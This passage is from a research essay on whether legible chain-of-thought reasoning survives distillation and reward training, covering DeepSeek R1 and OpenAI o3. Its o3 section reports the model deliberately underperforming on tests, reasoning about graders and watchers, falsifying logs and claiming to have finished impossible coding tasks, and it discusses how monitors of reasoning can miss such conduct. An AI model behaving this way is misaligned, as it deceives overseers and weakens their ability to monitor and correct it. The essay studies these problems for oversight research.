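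A similar chain could estimate a model's prior for reasoning style. A researcher would show the model a trace, have it solve a new problem in the same style, and repeat the process with the new trace. This would help distinguish persistence from decay. However, the style a model falls back on when imitating a prompt may differ from the one it falls back on after fine-tuning.

In *Searching for Structure*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024) repeated the experiments on invented languages with copies of Llama 3 70B in place of people. The models named items made up of shapes that varied in form, colour and number, which were described to them in text. Two copies learned random labels for 15 of the 27 items from examples in their prompts, played a game in which one named an item and the other tried to identify it, and then labelled all 27. Some structure emerged within a single generation.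 In the most systematic language, labels for items with two shapes generally ended in *pepi* and labels for items with three in *pitite*.

They then ran six chains of eight generations. Each new generation learned some of the labels from whichever of the previous generation's two models had the more systematic language. Copying became far more accurate after one generation, as it does with people. But the labels grew longer and more ambiguous. The share of distinct labels fell from 71% to 52%, and the models did not get better at the game.

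With only six chains, the fall in distinct labels is barely significant. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that nothing pushed the models to shorten labels, because the whole vocabulary fitted easily in their prompts. The models also always chose the most probable next token, so an accidental duplicate could make further duplicates more likely. The chains show that text can get longer and easier for models to learn while becoming less informative to a reader. Among the 12 reasoning models that Roytburg and colleagues compared, longer traces were generally more useful to a weak reader, but this may not hold after several generations of copying.

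Results from fixed models don't directly apply to training. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that the variety of sentences can even increase when a fixed model repeatedly rewrites text.

### Seeded iterated learning

Copying can also repair a language. Before reasoning models existed, researchers trained pairs of models to complete tasks by talking to each other, and found that the models gradually stopped using normal English, which they called language drift. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) gives examples from earlier work, such as a model that shortened "is it a cat?" to "is cat?" and another that used "an old teaching" to mean an old man. The task reward did not depend on normal English, so training did nothing to preserve it.

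Seeded iterated learning alternates between the task and imitation:

1. Start with a model that has learned from human text. This is the student.
2. Make a copy of the student, and train the copy on the task for a limited time. This is the teacher.
3. Have the teacher write messages for many examples of the task.
4. Train the student, which has not had the task training, to imitate those messages for a limited time. Then return to step 2 with the improved student.

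The teacher's messages contain both its new skill and its new quirks. The method relies on the student learning regular patterns faster than odd ones, so that if imitation stops early enough, the student gains most of the skill and few of the quirks. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model*, found direct evidence of this in small networks. When a new network learned an unstructured language, its messages were at first more structured than the examples and only later matched them.

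Lu and colleagues tested the method on a translation game. One model translated French into English, and another translated that English into German. Training rewarded only the German, so the English was in a similar position to a chain of thought during RLVR. The researchers scored both translations in BLEU points, which reflect how closely a translation matches a human one.

| Training method | Change in German | Change in English |
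|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | +11.3 | −10.2 |
| Seeded iterated learning | +12.6 | About 0 |

With the task reward alone, the English became ungrammatical and filled up with repeated words and invented words such as "acacgame". A limit on message length slowed the drift, but the English score still fell by 6 points. Seeded iterated learning prevented the drift and also produced the best German.

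Two further tests support the explanation. In most rounds, a separate language model rated the student's English as more natural than its teacher's, so imitation removed some of the drift. When Lu and colleagues stopped the procedure partway and continued training with the task reward alone, the English score began to drop sharply, while the German score kept improving. The method limits drift only while it continues. A model that went through several rounds of imitation and then a long final stage of reward training could lose what the earlier rounds had preserved.

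Continuing to train on human text during the task also stopped the drift. With enough weight on the human text, the English was slightly better than with seeded iterated learning, but the German was up to 3.6 points worse. In a follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), the English of models trained on human text alongside the task suddenly collapsed after about 150,000 steps. Models trained with seeded iterated learning avoided this collapse but assigned lower probability to real human translations. Combining the methods by training the teacher on human text alongside the task produced the best English. Adding human text to the student's training examples worked less well, and the results depended heavily on the proportions.

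These were small translation networks, and the scores measured whether the English was natural and accurate, which is easier than measuring whether someone can follow an argument. But the same sequence of reward training and imitation has since become common in reasoning models, including DeepSeek's. The translation results suggest that the outcome depends on which model does the imitating. A student with a strong prior for human language can correct some of its teacher's drift, while a model that continues training from the drifted weights doesn't have that advantage.

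### Repeated distillation of reasoning traces

The most direct test of whether readability survives would be to train a series of reasoning models, each on the traces of the one before, and score the legibility of every generation's traces. No experiment of this kind appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) measures the legibility of traces, but it compares training methods, not generations.

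Developers may already be privately training models on text written by earlier ones. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that AI companies probably save the reasoning traces from successful reinforcement learning runs and use them in the pretraining or cold start of later models, but it cites no documents that confirm this. It also argues that developers could easily override an inherited behaviour they noticed, but that broader attitudes would be harder to change.

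Several experiments repeat training on model-written reasoning, but for purposes other than testing whether it stays readable. In *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026), the model from each round becomes both the student and the teacher of the next, and the teacher also sees the correct solution. The method also trains on shorter versions of the model's own reasoning, which directly pushes the model toward brevity. If its reasoning became harder to read, it would therefore be difficult to attribute the change to repeated training. *Superficial Self-Improved Reasoners Benefit from Model Merging* (2025) found that models trained on their own solutions seemed to improve while they memorised training data and became worse at reasoning in general.

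The closest evidence on style comes from chemistry. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-8B to predict the products of chemical reactions. The model first imitated 40,000 reasoning traces from a stronger model, Kimi K3. It then trained on its own correct traces, and finally on pairs of its correct and incorrect traces. At each stage, the researchers counted how many traces contained phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider".

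Before training, Qwen3-8B used such phrases in every trace, while only 11% of the teacher's traces contained one. After imitation, the student used them in 13% of its traces, and after both rounds of self-training in 15%. Because the teacher's style was so different from the student's original one, this is clear evidence that the teacher's style persisted. The small rise could be the start of a return to the original style, but it is only about two points, compared with an initial gap of nearly 90 between student and teacher.

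This was one model in successive stages of training, so the style was never passed to a new model whose own prior might have pulled it back. Phrase counts are also a poor measure of legibility, since a trace with no second thoughts may be easier to read. The teacher had been given the correct product when it wrote its traces, which may be why it rarely reconsidered. The student therefore learned to reason as if explaining a known answer, and did the same on problems where it had not been given the answer.

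Experiments that train a new model in each generation have tracked simpler traits. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), Roe and colleagues trained models to show one of seven traits, then repeatedly trained each new model on the previous one's output. Another model scored the strength of the trait and the coherence of the writing. The traits usually faded or held steady. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the writing became less coherent.

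Earlier work had shown that one model can pass a preference to another through training data that never mentions it. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed such a preference for ten generations. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on those numbers alone, had it write sequences to train the next copy, and repeated the process. The first model mentioned owls in every answer to questions about animals. The rate fell to 55.6% after one generation and 21.1% after ten, while the original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. After the first generation, the rate fell on average by about a tenth of its previous value per generation, much like the slow decay towards a prior in the worked example with two reasoning styles.

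The three lines of models in this experiment are not a random sample, because the researchers chose two of the starting models for producing plenty of usable numbers. A reasoning style should also be easier to pass on than a preference for owls, since every trace displays it. But one result applies to any inherited trait. When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt (the instructions that normally precede a conversation), the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls altogether. Yet the researchers still measured a shift toward the owl preference in the models' internal activity on every question. When they added the shift from a tenth-generation model to the original model's activity, the original model began to mention owls, even without the system prompt. A style that seems to have vanished from a model's traces may therefore still be present in the model and reappear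 under different instructions.

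## From DeepSeek-R1-Zero to R1 and its distilled students

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has published enough about its training for outsiders to follow a reasoning style from one model to the next, which most developers have not. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone; DeepSeek-R1, which learned from edited traces that originated with R1-Zero; and six smaller models distilled from R1.

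### Reasoning without examples

Guo and colleagues trained R1-Zero by applying RLVR directly to the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base. They skipped the cold start because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. They rewarded it for correct answers and for placing its reasoning between two tags, regardless of how that reasoning was worded. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

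The wording of the reasoning also changed, with words such as "mistake", "verify" and "check" becoming five to seven times as common. "Wait" hardly appeared at first, then surged after step 8,000. Readers can easily follow this drift. They have more trouble when R1-Zero mixes English and Chinese in a single trace, and Guo and colleagues call the model's readability poor. They suggest that the mixing may arise because V3-Base learned mostly from Chinese and English text. If so, the learner's prior is partly responsible, but people seldom switch languages halfway through a proof, so the reward training probably contributed as well.

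R1-Zero isn't quite a first generation, because the pretraining data for its base model, V3-Base, included some web pages with many answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek didn't deliberately add model-written text to that data, but R1-Zero may still have picked up some habits from OpenAI's models before its own training began.

### Editing traces for the next model

DeepSeek made the cold-start examples for R1 by editing R1-Zero's output. It collected thousands of questions, had R1-Zero write several traces for each, and kept those that reached the right answer in a readable format. Automatic rules removed repetitive and mixed-language text. DeepSeek-V3, the version of the base model trained to follow instructions, then rewrote the traces, translating the reasoning into the language of the question where necessary. People also rewrote some traces in a conversational style as examples for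 a model to imitate, and people checked the results.

DeepSeek changed the style of R1's reasoning to please users rather than to help overseers. Guo and colleagues say that users find reasoning more engaging in the first person. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". They also warn that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

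R1 therefore learned from edited versions of R1-Zero's text. Editing can remove parts that R1-Zero relied on to reach the answer. Only the later reinforcement learning tested whether the edited text still helped a model solve problems.

DeepSeek alternated between imitation and reward training, and named the intermediate models Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. GPQA Diamond, in the last column, is a set of graduate-level science questions.

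| Model | Training | Pressure on the wording of the reasoning | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning from V3-Base | None | 77.9% | 75.8% |
| Dev1 | SFT from V3-Base on thousands of edited traces | Selection and rewriting | 59.0% | 66.1% |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning from Dev1 | Direct: a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0% | 70.7% |
| Dev3 | SFT from V3-Base on about 800,000 examples | Selection | 78.1% | 71.2% |
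| R1 | Reinforcement learning from Dev3 | Direct: the language reward and a harmlessness reward | 79.8% | 71.5% |

The first round of imitation lowered the AIME score by 19 points, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small number of cold-start examples. Later training more than recovered the loss on the AIME, but R1 still scored lower than R1-Zero on GPQA Diamond and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8% versus 88.1%). Readability may account for some of this gap, but the training data also changed in many other ways, so we can't tell from the table how much.

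### The reward for keeping to one language

In both later rounds of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

The reward directly pressures the model to write in the language of the question. If the question is in English and the model writes 450 words of English and 50 of Chinese, it earns 0.9.

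The reward looks weak beside the reward for correctness, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct trace with some Chinese earns 1.9 in total, and an incorrect one in pure English earns 1. But DeepSeek's training method compares each answer with the others to the same question. Answer *i*, with reward *r*ᵢ, receives an advantage, which sets how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

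*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a problem is easy and all 16 answers are correct. Fifteen are in pure English, and one mixes languages and has a language score of 0.9. The rewards hardly differ, so the standard deviation is tiny. Dividing by it gives the mixed answer an advantage of −3.9, and training strongly discourages it. If the problem is hard and only eight answers are correct, including the mixed one, the mixed answer has an advantage of +0.8, against +1.0 for the other correct answers, so training still encourages it. The language reward therefore discourages mixing more strongly on problems the model already solves than on those it is still learning to solve.

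Guo and colleagues tested the effect of this language-consistency reward on a 7-billion-parameter student trained on the same cold-start data as R1. As reinforcement learning went on, the student's language consistency declined without the reward and stayed stable with it. Its mathematics scores were about the same either way, but its coding scores were slightly lower with the reward.

This is the closest the DeepSeek line comes to a direct test of persistence. The student learned a readable style from edited examples, then gradually lost it under RLVR, which left the wording free to change. Lu and colleagues saw the same thing in their translation game when the rounds of imitation stopped. But DeepSeek tested only one small model and measured only language mixing. That is an imperfect measure of readability, because a trace can be entirely in English and impossible to follow, or switch between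 English and Chinese and still be clear to a bilingual reader.

### Filtering, and a fresh start from the base model

The cold start and the language reward did not make Dev2 reliably readable. When DeepSeek used Dev2 to write examples for the next round of SFT, it found the output "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read". It kept only traces with correct answers and removed those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek then added about 200,000 examples for tasks such as writing and translation.

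DeepSeek then trained V3-Base on these examples instead of continuing with Dev2. This resembles seeded iterated learning, because the new learner hasn't had its teacher's reward training and may correct some of the teacher's drift. DeepSeek also filtered the traces, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement, if any, came from restarting from V3-Base.

Mathematics and code made up 75% of the training examples, while science and logic together made up less than 3%.

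R1's final round of reinforcement learning put direct pressure on the reasoning in two ways. The language reward continued, and a reward model trained on responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe" scored the whole response, including the reasoning. Davies and Bearman's warning applies to this safety reward, since a model can satisfy it by leaving a harmful thought out of its text. The helpfulness reward covered only the final summary, which DeepSeek hoped would limit interference with the reasoning, though its effects may still spill over. The safety and helpfulness rewards, both preference-based, applied only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

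The six distilled students ranged from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters and started from models in the Qwen and Llama families. They learned by SFT alone, on the same 800,000 examples, so no reward acted on their reasoning. Most of the reasoning in those examples came from Dev2, although R1 is usually called the students' teacher. R1 learned from the same reasoning and then went through a further round of reward training.

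### How other open-weight developers choose their traces

Other companies that release their models' weights generally follow the same order of cold start, RLVR and a final round of reinforcement learning on general tasks. For Qwen3, Alibaba's Qwen team removed cold-start traces that were incomprehensible, showed signs of guesswork, or contained reasoning that didn't match the answer. Filtering out guesswork may make traces more reliable, but it also leaves the student with few examples of a model admitting to a guess. The student may still guess on hard problems and write as if it hadn't.

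Practice varies more in the later stages. It is unclear whether Qwen3's preference training covered the chain of thought. MiniMax trained M1's reasoning against a reward model that favoured long text, and had to keep adjusting the reward model as M1 learned to exploit that preference. Moonshot penalised length so heavily in Kimi K2 that the model's reasoning ran to a paragraph at most. The readability of such models' reasoning reflects a good deal of selection and pressure, so it is weak evidence of how well a style survives without them.

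### Fourteen models and an illegibility score

R1 later became a leading example of the claim that reward training makes reasoning illegible. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Jose had GPT-4o score traces from 14 models, with higher scores for less legible traces and scores of 7 or more for highly illegible ones. R1-Zero averaged 4.59, R1 4.30 and the distilled students about 3.3. R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then produced coherent final answers. Claude models were more legible. Reasoning was less legible on harder questions and, within the same training paradigm, in larger models.

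Jose also tested whether the illegible text helped the model answer, by cutting traces off at a legibility threshold and having the model answer from what was left. Accuracy fell by 53%. This suggests that the text after the cutoff was useful, but it doesn't show that gibberish works better than plain English, because a model may do worse simply from having fewer tokens in which to reason.

The students' lower scores do not establish that distillation makes reasoning more readable, because the study could not separate several possible explanations. Distillation may have helped because DeepSeek had removed the least readable traces from the training data, and the students already tended to use ordinary language. They also had no reward training after the imitation stage that could have made their reasoning less readable. But most of the students were much smaller than R1, and smaller models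 tended to be more legible anyway.

R1 also scored surprisingly close to R1-Zero, only 0.29 better. DeepSeek had rewritten R1's cold-start traces, rewarded consistent language and filtered the examples for the second round of SFT, and had done none of this for R1-Zero.

### The rerun

R1's weights are public, so many companies host copies of it. Jose's requests for R1 had gone to a host called Targon. Another researcher reran the experiment with Jose's code and the same judge, but sent the requests to a different host, Novita. Both runs used 100 questions from GPQA Diamond, without the multiple-choice options, and collected three traces per question.

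| | Jose's run | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.30 | 2.28 |
| Traces scoring 3 or more | 79.3% | 33% |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No trace in the rerun scored above 5, and only three scored 5. The answers also improved. On the questions where Jose's traces had been least legible, with an average score of 7 or more, the share of wrong answers fell from 78% to 48%. If the gibberish had been a private code that helped R1 think, a copy of R1 that didn't use it should have done worse. More likely, something was wrong with the first host's copy.

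DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service, so the comparison has no official version to check against. The researcher first tried both Novita and Microsoft's Azure, but dropped Azure because many of its responses were cut off before reaching an answer. Even so, Targon's illegible output is still the outlier, and nothing in the rerun suggests that a working copy of R1 often writes gibberish.

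Jose found the rerun convincing and accepted that the paper did not support some of its claims. Jose said that, in hindsight, the study should have tested how capable each host's copy was. Others had also told Jose that the judge sometimes gave high illegibility scores to text that was legible but hard to follow.

Jose still found the evidence that models make some use of illegible text interesting, and suspected that the Qwen results depended less on the host. In a further test, with 100 traces for each of 100 questions, legibility had very little overall relationship to correctness, although on many individual questions the more legible traces did noticeably better or worse. Jose also noted that illegible reasoning could help a model reach an answer even if clear reasoning would help it more. The researcher behind the rerun agreed, having argued only that legible text could have given R1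 any benefit it got from gibberish.

The score of 4.30 should no longer count as a measure of R1's legibility, and the claim that the students were more legible than R1 should be dropped too. By the rerun's figure, R1 would be more legible than the students, but that comparison isn't reliable either, because nobody has checked whether their scores had a similar problem. The evidence that R1-Zero's traces were hard to read is stronger, since DeepSeek itself found them so and had no reason to exaggerate. R1-Zero's exact score is less certain without a rerun.

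### Students copy habits of thought

A student can also inherit its teacher's approach to problems. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, collected correct solutions to the same roughly 500,000 mathematics problems from two teachers, a later version of R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They trained separate copies of four base models on each teacher's solutions.

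To compare the teachers, they had another model label each reasoning step as proposing a new approach, deducing something from the current one, checking a result or backtracking. R1 proposed new approaches in 33.3% of its steps and gpt-oss in 22.5%. R1 also often abandoned an approach before working out where it led. After proposing one, it immediately proposed another 53% of the time, compared with 34% for gpt-oss.

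The students picked up these habits. On new competition problems, a Qwen3-8B student of R1 was 12% more likely to follow one proposal with another than a Qwen3-8B student of gpt-oss. This difference is smaller than the one between the teachers, whether the 12% is in percentage points or a relative increase. The habits may have weakened when passed to the students, or the new problems may have called for less branching.

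Students of gpt-oss were more accurate than students of R1 in every pairing. Averaged over five benchmarks, the gap was about five points for the three Qwen models and 21 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Yet the students predicted R1's text more easily during training. Li and colleagues explain that R1's traces contain more routine text, such as simple arithmetic, and proportionally fewer of the words that mark a turn in the argument. Text that is easy to copy can carry less information, as with the two-word alien languages.

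Two further experiments support this account. When the researchers deleted a random tenth of the steps from every trace and retrained the students, students of gpt-oss lost more accuracy than students of R1, some of which improved slightly. Removing the R1 traces with the most branching also improved its students, by up to 3.6 points on average. Length was not the problem, since removing the longest traces made students worse.

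This gives developers a practical reason to prefer direct traces, which could unintentionally change the style of later models. The effect on readers is hard to predict. Roytburg and colleagues found that the original R1's traces helped the small models they tested more than GPT-OSS-120B's did, yet Li and colleagues found gpt-oss the better teacher. Although the studies used different measures and different versions of R1, the best traces for training are evidently not always the ones that help a weak reader most. A developer who selects traces only for the next model's accuracy could pass on a style that is harder for a weak monitor to use.

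### Better answers with worse reasons

Imitation can also make a student's reasoning less accurate while its answers improve. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on a DeepSeek model's solutions to medical exam questions. They then gave a judge model the question, the correct answer and one step of the reasoning at a time, and told it to look only for factual errors and ignore tone and confidence.

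| | Before distillation | After distillation | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, by majority vote of 64 attempts | 74.7% | 84.4% | – |
| Steps with an error, according to the judge | 30.6% | 50.3% | 17.3% |
| Steps with an error, according to a clinician | 27.4% | 40.7% | 2.4% |

The clinician checked only 150 steps, without knowing which model had written them. The exact error rates are uncertain because they varied between judge models, but every judge found more errors after distillation. The increase remained after Jiang and colleagues controlled for writing style, length and how they divided the text into steps.

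The answers improved mainly because distillation shifted votes between options that the student already sometimes chose. On most of the questions it newly got right, the correct option had been its second choice. This could happen without much gain in medical knowledge. The student had also learned to write smooth explanations like its teacher's, full of claims about symptoms and mechanisms that it lacked the knowledge to get right.

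Readers would find this hard to notice, because the student wrote smoother prose after distillation. Discarding traces with wrong answers, as DeepSeek did, wouldn't solve the problem. On questions that the model answered correctly both before and after distillation, the share of wrong steps still rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. A developer who trained the next model on these traces would be using text that had passed the usual filter but still contained many errors.

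The problem was smaller in larger students. In a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, errors rose from 22.8% to 30.6%. Distillation improved the steps of Mistral-7B, a weaker model that made many more errors before distillation. The effect did not appear in tests outside medicine, on mathematics and general science. Jiang and colleagues think it appears when a short answer places few constraints on the explanation and the student is fluent enough to sound like an expert. In mathematics, a false step is more likely to lead to a wrong answer, so checking answers does more to keep the reasoning sound.

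### What passes between companies

DeepSeek's distilled students could learn from full reasoning traces because DeepSeek had access to them. Developers who want to learn from a rival's closed model usually see much less. Companies often replace detailed reasoning with brief summaries to protect it from copying, according to *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025). OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, uses the term adversarial distillation for the systematic and unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to help train or reproduce another.

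In *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that exact reasoning traces help a student model more than summaries do. According to O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026), the company trained students on coding and defensive security tasks. Those given exact traces still did better after SFT and a small amount of reinforcement learning. However, Kopiczko and colleagues found that summaries are also quite useful.

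Withholding the teacher's traces narrows the transmission bottleneck, because the student sees only the problem, the answer and perhaps a few sentences about the method. It has to supply the rest of the reasoning from its prior or discover it through its own reinforcement learning. In the worked example with two reasoning styles, a student that sees no traces has a 0.30 chance of being legible, the same as its prior, however its teacher reasons.

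Summaries affect style differently because companies write them for people to read. They work like the filter in the worked example that passed on only marked traces, so a student that learns to reason by imitating them could inherit a readable style that its teacher doesn't use. But a summary usually leaves out failed attempts and corrections, so the student still has to learn how to search for an answer. If it learns this through RLVR, it could gradually lose the readable style, as the model did in DeepSeek's test without the language reward.

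A company could also publish detailed reasoning in a form that is less useful for copying the model. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* does this by removing the model's remarks to itself and reordering its intermediate conclusions. Readers still get the information, but student models of various sizes learn less from the reformulated traces. The students seem to depend on features of a trace that people don't need. This would be better for users than a brief summary, although a reordered trace no longer shows how the model arrived at its answer. O'Shei objects to hiding reasoning because the reasoning is often the first sign that an agent has gone off course.

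A company can still train its own successor models on the raw traces, including any habits that make them hard to read, while outsiders learn from cleaned-up text. An unreadable style could therefore pass down a closed line of models without appearing in the models that other companies train to imitate them.

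## OpenAI's o3 and the models that followed it

Outsiders would normally find it hard to notice if a closed line of models developed an unreadable reasoning style, but they have seen some of the reasoning of OpenAI's models. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and showed users summaries of its reasoning instead of raw traces, but a few outside testers saw raw traces and published excerpts. These excerpts contain odd vocabulary, and some of the same words appear in excerpts from GPT-5 and a later model.

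### "Disclaim", "overshadow" and "marinade"

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a study on training models not to scheme, meaning to covertly pursue goals their developers didn't intend. The study's reasoning traces show o3 using English words such as "disclaim", "overshadow", "illusions", "vantage" and "marinade" where an English speaker wouldn't expect them. In one trace, o3 considers failing a test on purpose, writes that it can "elegantly pick overshadow to appear not incompetent maybe moderate", and then plans to get half the answers right. A reader can follow this plan without knowing what "overshadow" means. Other passages, such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", contain nothing a reader can follow.

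The researchers compared how often words appeared in the traces and in ordinary web text. When o3 answered graduate-level science questions, "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common as on the web. At that rate, a word that normally appears once in ten million words would appear about once in every 170. The odd words were more common on the science questions than in the tests for scheming, so they can't just be a reaction to strange scenarios about deception.

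Some of these words seem to have a meaning. o3 sometimes used "overshadow" as a noun ("They may test overshadow"), and readers could often work out from context what disclaiming illusions of something meant. Others look more like verbal tics. "Marinade" appeared 114 times in the tests for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), 100 of them in the phrase "they parted disclaim marinade".

Reward training could produce such a tic by accident. If a model starts repeating itself on a long problem, recovers, and gets the right answer, the reward reinforces the whole trace, including the repetition. Meta reported a similar effect when training a coding model. Gibberish usually received lower rewards and became rarer at first, but it could increase later, when some traces containing it succeeded.

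### Familiar words with new meanings

A reader will notice "marinade" in a physics problem, but may miss an ordinary word whose meaning has changed. In March 2026, OpenAI published a post by Schoen and Nitishinskaya on metagaming, which is reasoning about oversight or rewards that are not part of the scenario a model has been given. For example, a model given the job of keeping records at a treatment plant is metagaming if it considers how a grader will score the records, but not if it considers what the plant's manager will think.

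Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied o3 at successive points in its reward training for capabilities, before any safety training. Early on, the model rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Later it used them more often, and more of those uses referred to something outside the scenario, such as whoever might be checking or scoring its work. The researchers found these words only after extensive manual review.

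The shift could happen in small steps. For example, "aggregator" might first mean a program that adds up results in a data-processing task. In another task, the model might naturally extend the word to whatever adds up its own test scores. If that trace earns a reward, training makes the new use more likely, and the reward doesn't require the model to explain it. Eventually the model might write that "the aggregator will notice" in a task that has no aggregator. This would require only a reward that ignores wording, though OpenAI has not shown that o3's words changed in exactly this way.

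The model also had more occasion to refer to its overseers as training went on. In alignment tests, the share of traces that mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during a part of training that included no alignment tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the wider rise in metagaming. In a test of whether the model would falsify a log, metagaming increased steadily while its reasoning stayed about the same length.

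Using "scoreboard" in its new sense is a failure of legibility rather than faithfulness, as *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses those terms, because the information is in the trace but a monitor may not understand it. The usual measures of legibility could easily miss this. A judge model might give a top score to a grammatical sentence about a scoreboard, and a reward for keeping to one language, like DeepSeek's, would not penalize it.

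Even a reader who knows the vocabulary may misjudge why the model acted. In a discussion of the OpenAI post *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, one of the researchers describes o3's early traces as so non-linear that they fit "many mutually exclusive stories" about its reasons. In one trace, the model is told that a high score will prevent its deployment. It concludes that the test is whether it is clever enough to fail on purpose, then notices that an incompetent model would fail too. Near the end it settles on failing anyway, to "demonstrate cunning". The researchers tested whether that line of thought caused the behaviour and got inconclusive results, even though the motive looks clear in the trace.

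### What changed after safety training

According to OpenAI's system card for o3, which covers the model's training and risks, the company used large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought and a safety method called deliberative alignment. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* explains that this method includes a round of SFT on examples in which a model recalls the company's safety rules and works out how to apply them. The model being trained learns to reproduce the reasoning as well as the answer.

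Traces of o3's reasoning from before its safety training were already hard to read. They contain phrases such as "overshadow parted illusions", and the model often calls itself "Myself". But the extreme repetition of "disclaim" and "illusions" was largely absent. It seems to have developed mostly during the safety training, when OpenAI applied SFT to the reasoning, although one might expect SFT to make the language more readable. One of the researchers on the anti-scheming study had blamed the reward training for all of o3's strange language until they saw the earlier traces.

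Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes a model's text more like the examples, which helps readers only if the examples are readable and the model learns them well. DeepSeek's cold-start traces were readable because DeepSeek had translated and rewritten them. In Lu and colleagues' translation game, the student that imitated the drifted messages had not been through the task training, whereas OpenAI applied SFT to a model that already had its own dialect. If OpenAI's examples contained traces of that dialect, SFT would have reinforced it. If they were in clean English, the model may have become unstable when its new habits conflicted with its old ones. Either could lead to repetition, and the published evidence doesn't show which is more likely.

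The researchers judged the repetition by reading examples and did not count loops before and after. They also compared the model from late in its reward training with the finished o3, so some part of the safety training other than SFT could be responsible. Still, the comparison is enough to reject the assumption that a round of SFT always makes reasoning easier to read.

Safety training also changed how often the model wrote about oversight, and the direction of the change depended on the test.

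| Test | Traces with metagaming, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not given |
| Underperforming to avoid an unwanted consequence | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

In the first row, the model almost stopped both falsifying logs and reasoning about who might be checking. OpenAI said it could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or still reasoned about being checked without writing it down. If the second explanation is right, the same training that made parts of o3's reasoning less legible also made other parts less faithful.

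### Whether monitors do worse on this kind of text

Monitorability mostly held steady in two large reward-training runs that OpenAI tracked in 2025, although monitors might be expected to struggle as a model's vocabulary moves away from English. On a test for sandbagging, monitorability appeared to fall late in a run, but Guan and colleagues later traced the fall to a flaw in the measurement.

The test compares how often a model gives a wrong answer with and without a reason to do so, using 30 attempts at each problem in each condition. The original analysis kept every problem that the model got wrong more often when it had the reason. But if the reason has no effect, chance will produce such a difference in about half of the problems. Late in the run, the model rarely sandbagged, so the monitor was being penalized for failing to detect sandbagging that wasn't there.

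The new analysis uses 60% of the attempts to decide whether a problem shows a real effect, which must be at least 1.96 times its standard error. It calculates the monitor's score from the other 40%, so a lucky result in the first group can't inflate the score. From about step 600 onwards, fewer than 10% of the problems passed this test, so OpenAI no longer treats those scores as reliable.

This removes one piece of evidence that reward training makes models harder to monitor, but it doesn't show that o3's dialect is harmless. A monitor can score well by catching a few obvious statements of intent and ignoring the rest of the text. It would have more trouble if those statements disappeared and only "the aggregator will notice" remained.

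### From GPT-5 to GPT-5.3-Codex

METR, an organisation that measures the abilities and risks of AI models, has published excerpts from the reasoning of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later model for programming. Both models' reasoning resembles o3's, and words such as "illusions" and "marinade" reappear. In one excerpt, GPT-5 writes "Now overshadow" and "Ear illusions" between sensible remarks about its next steps on a piece of code. GPT-5 also tends to leave stray quotation marks where a word should be, which o3 did not do.

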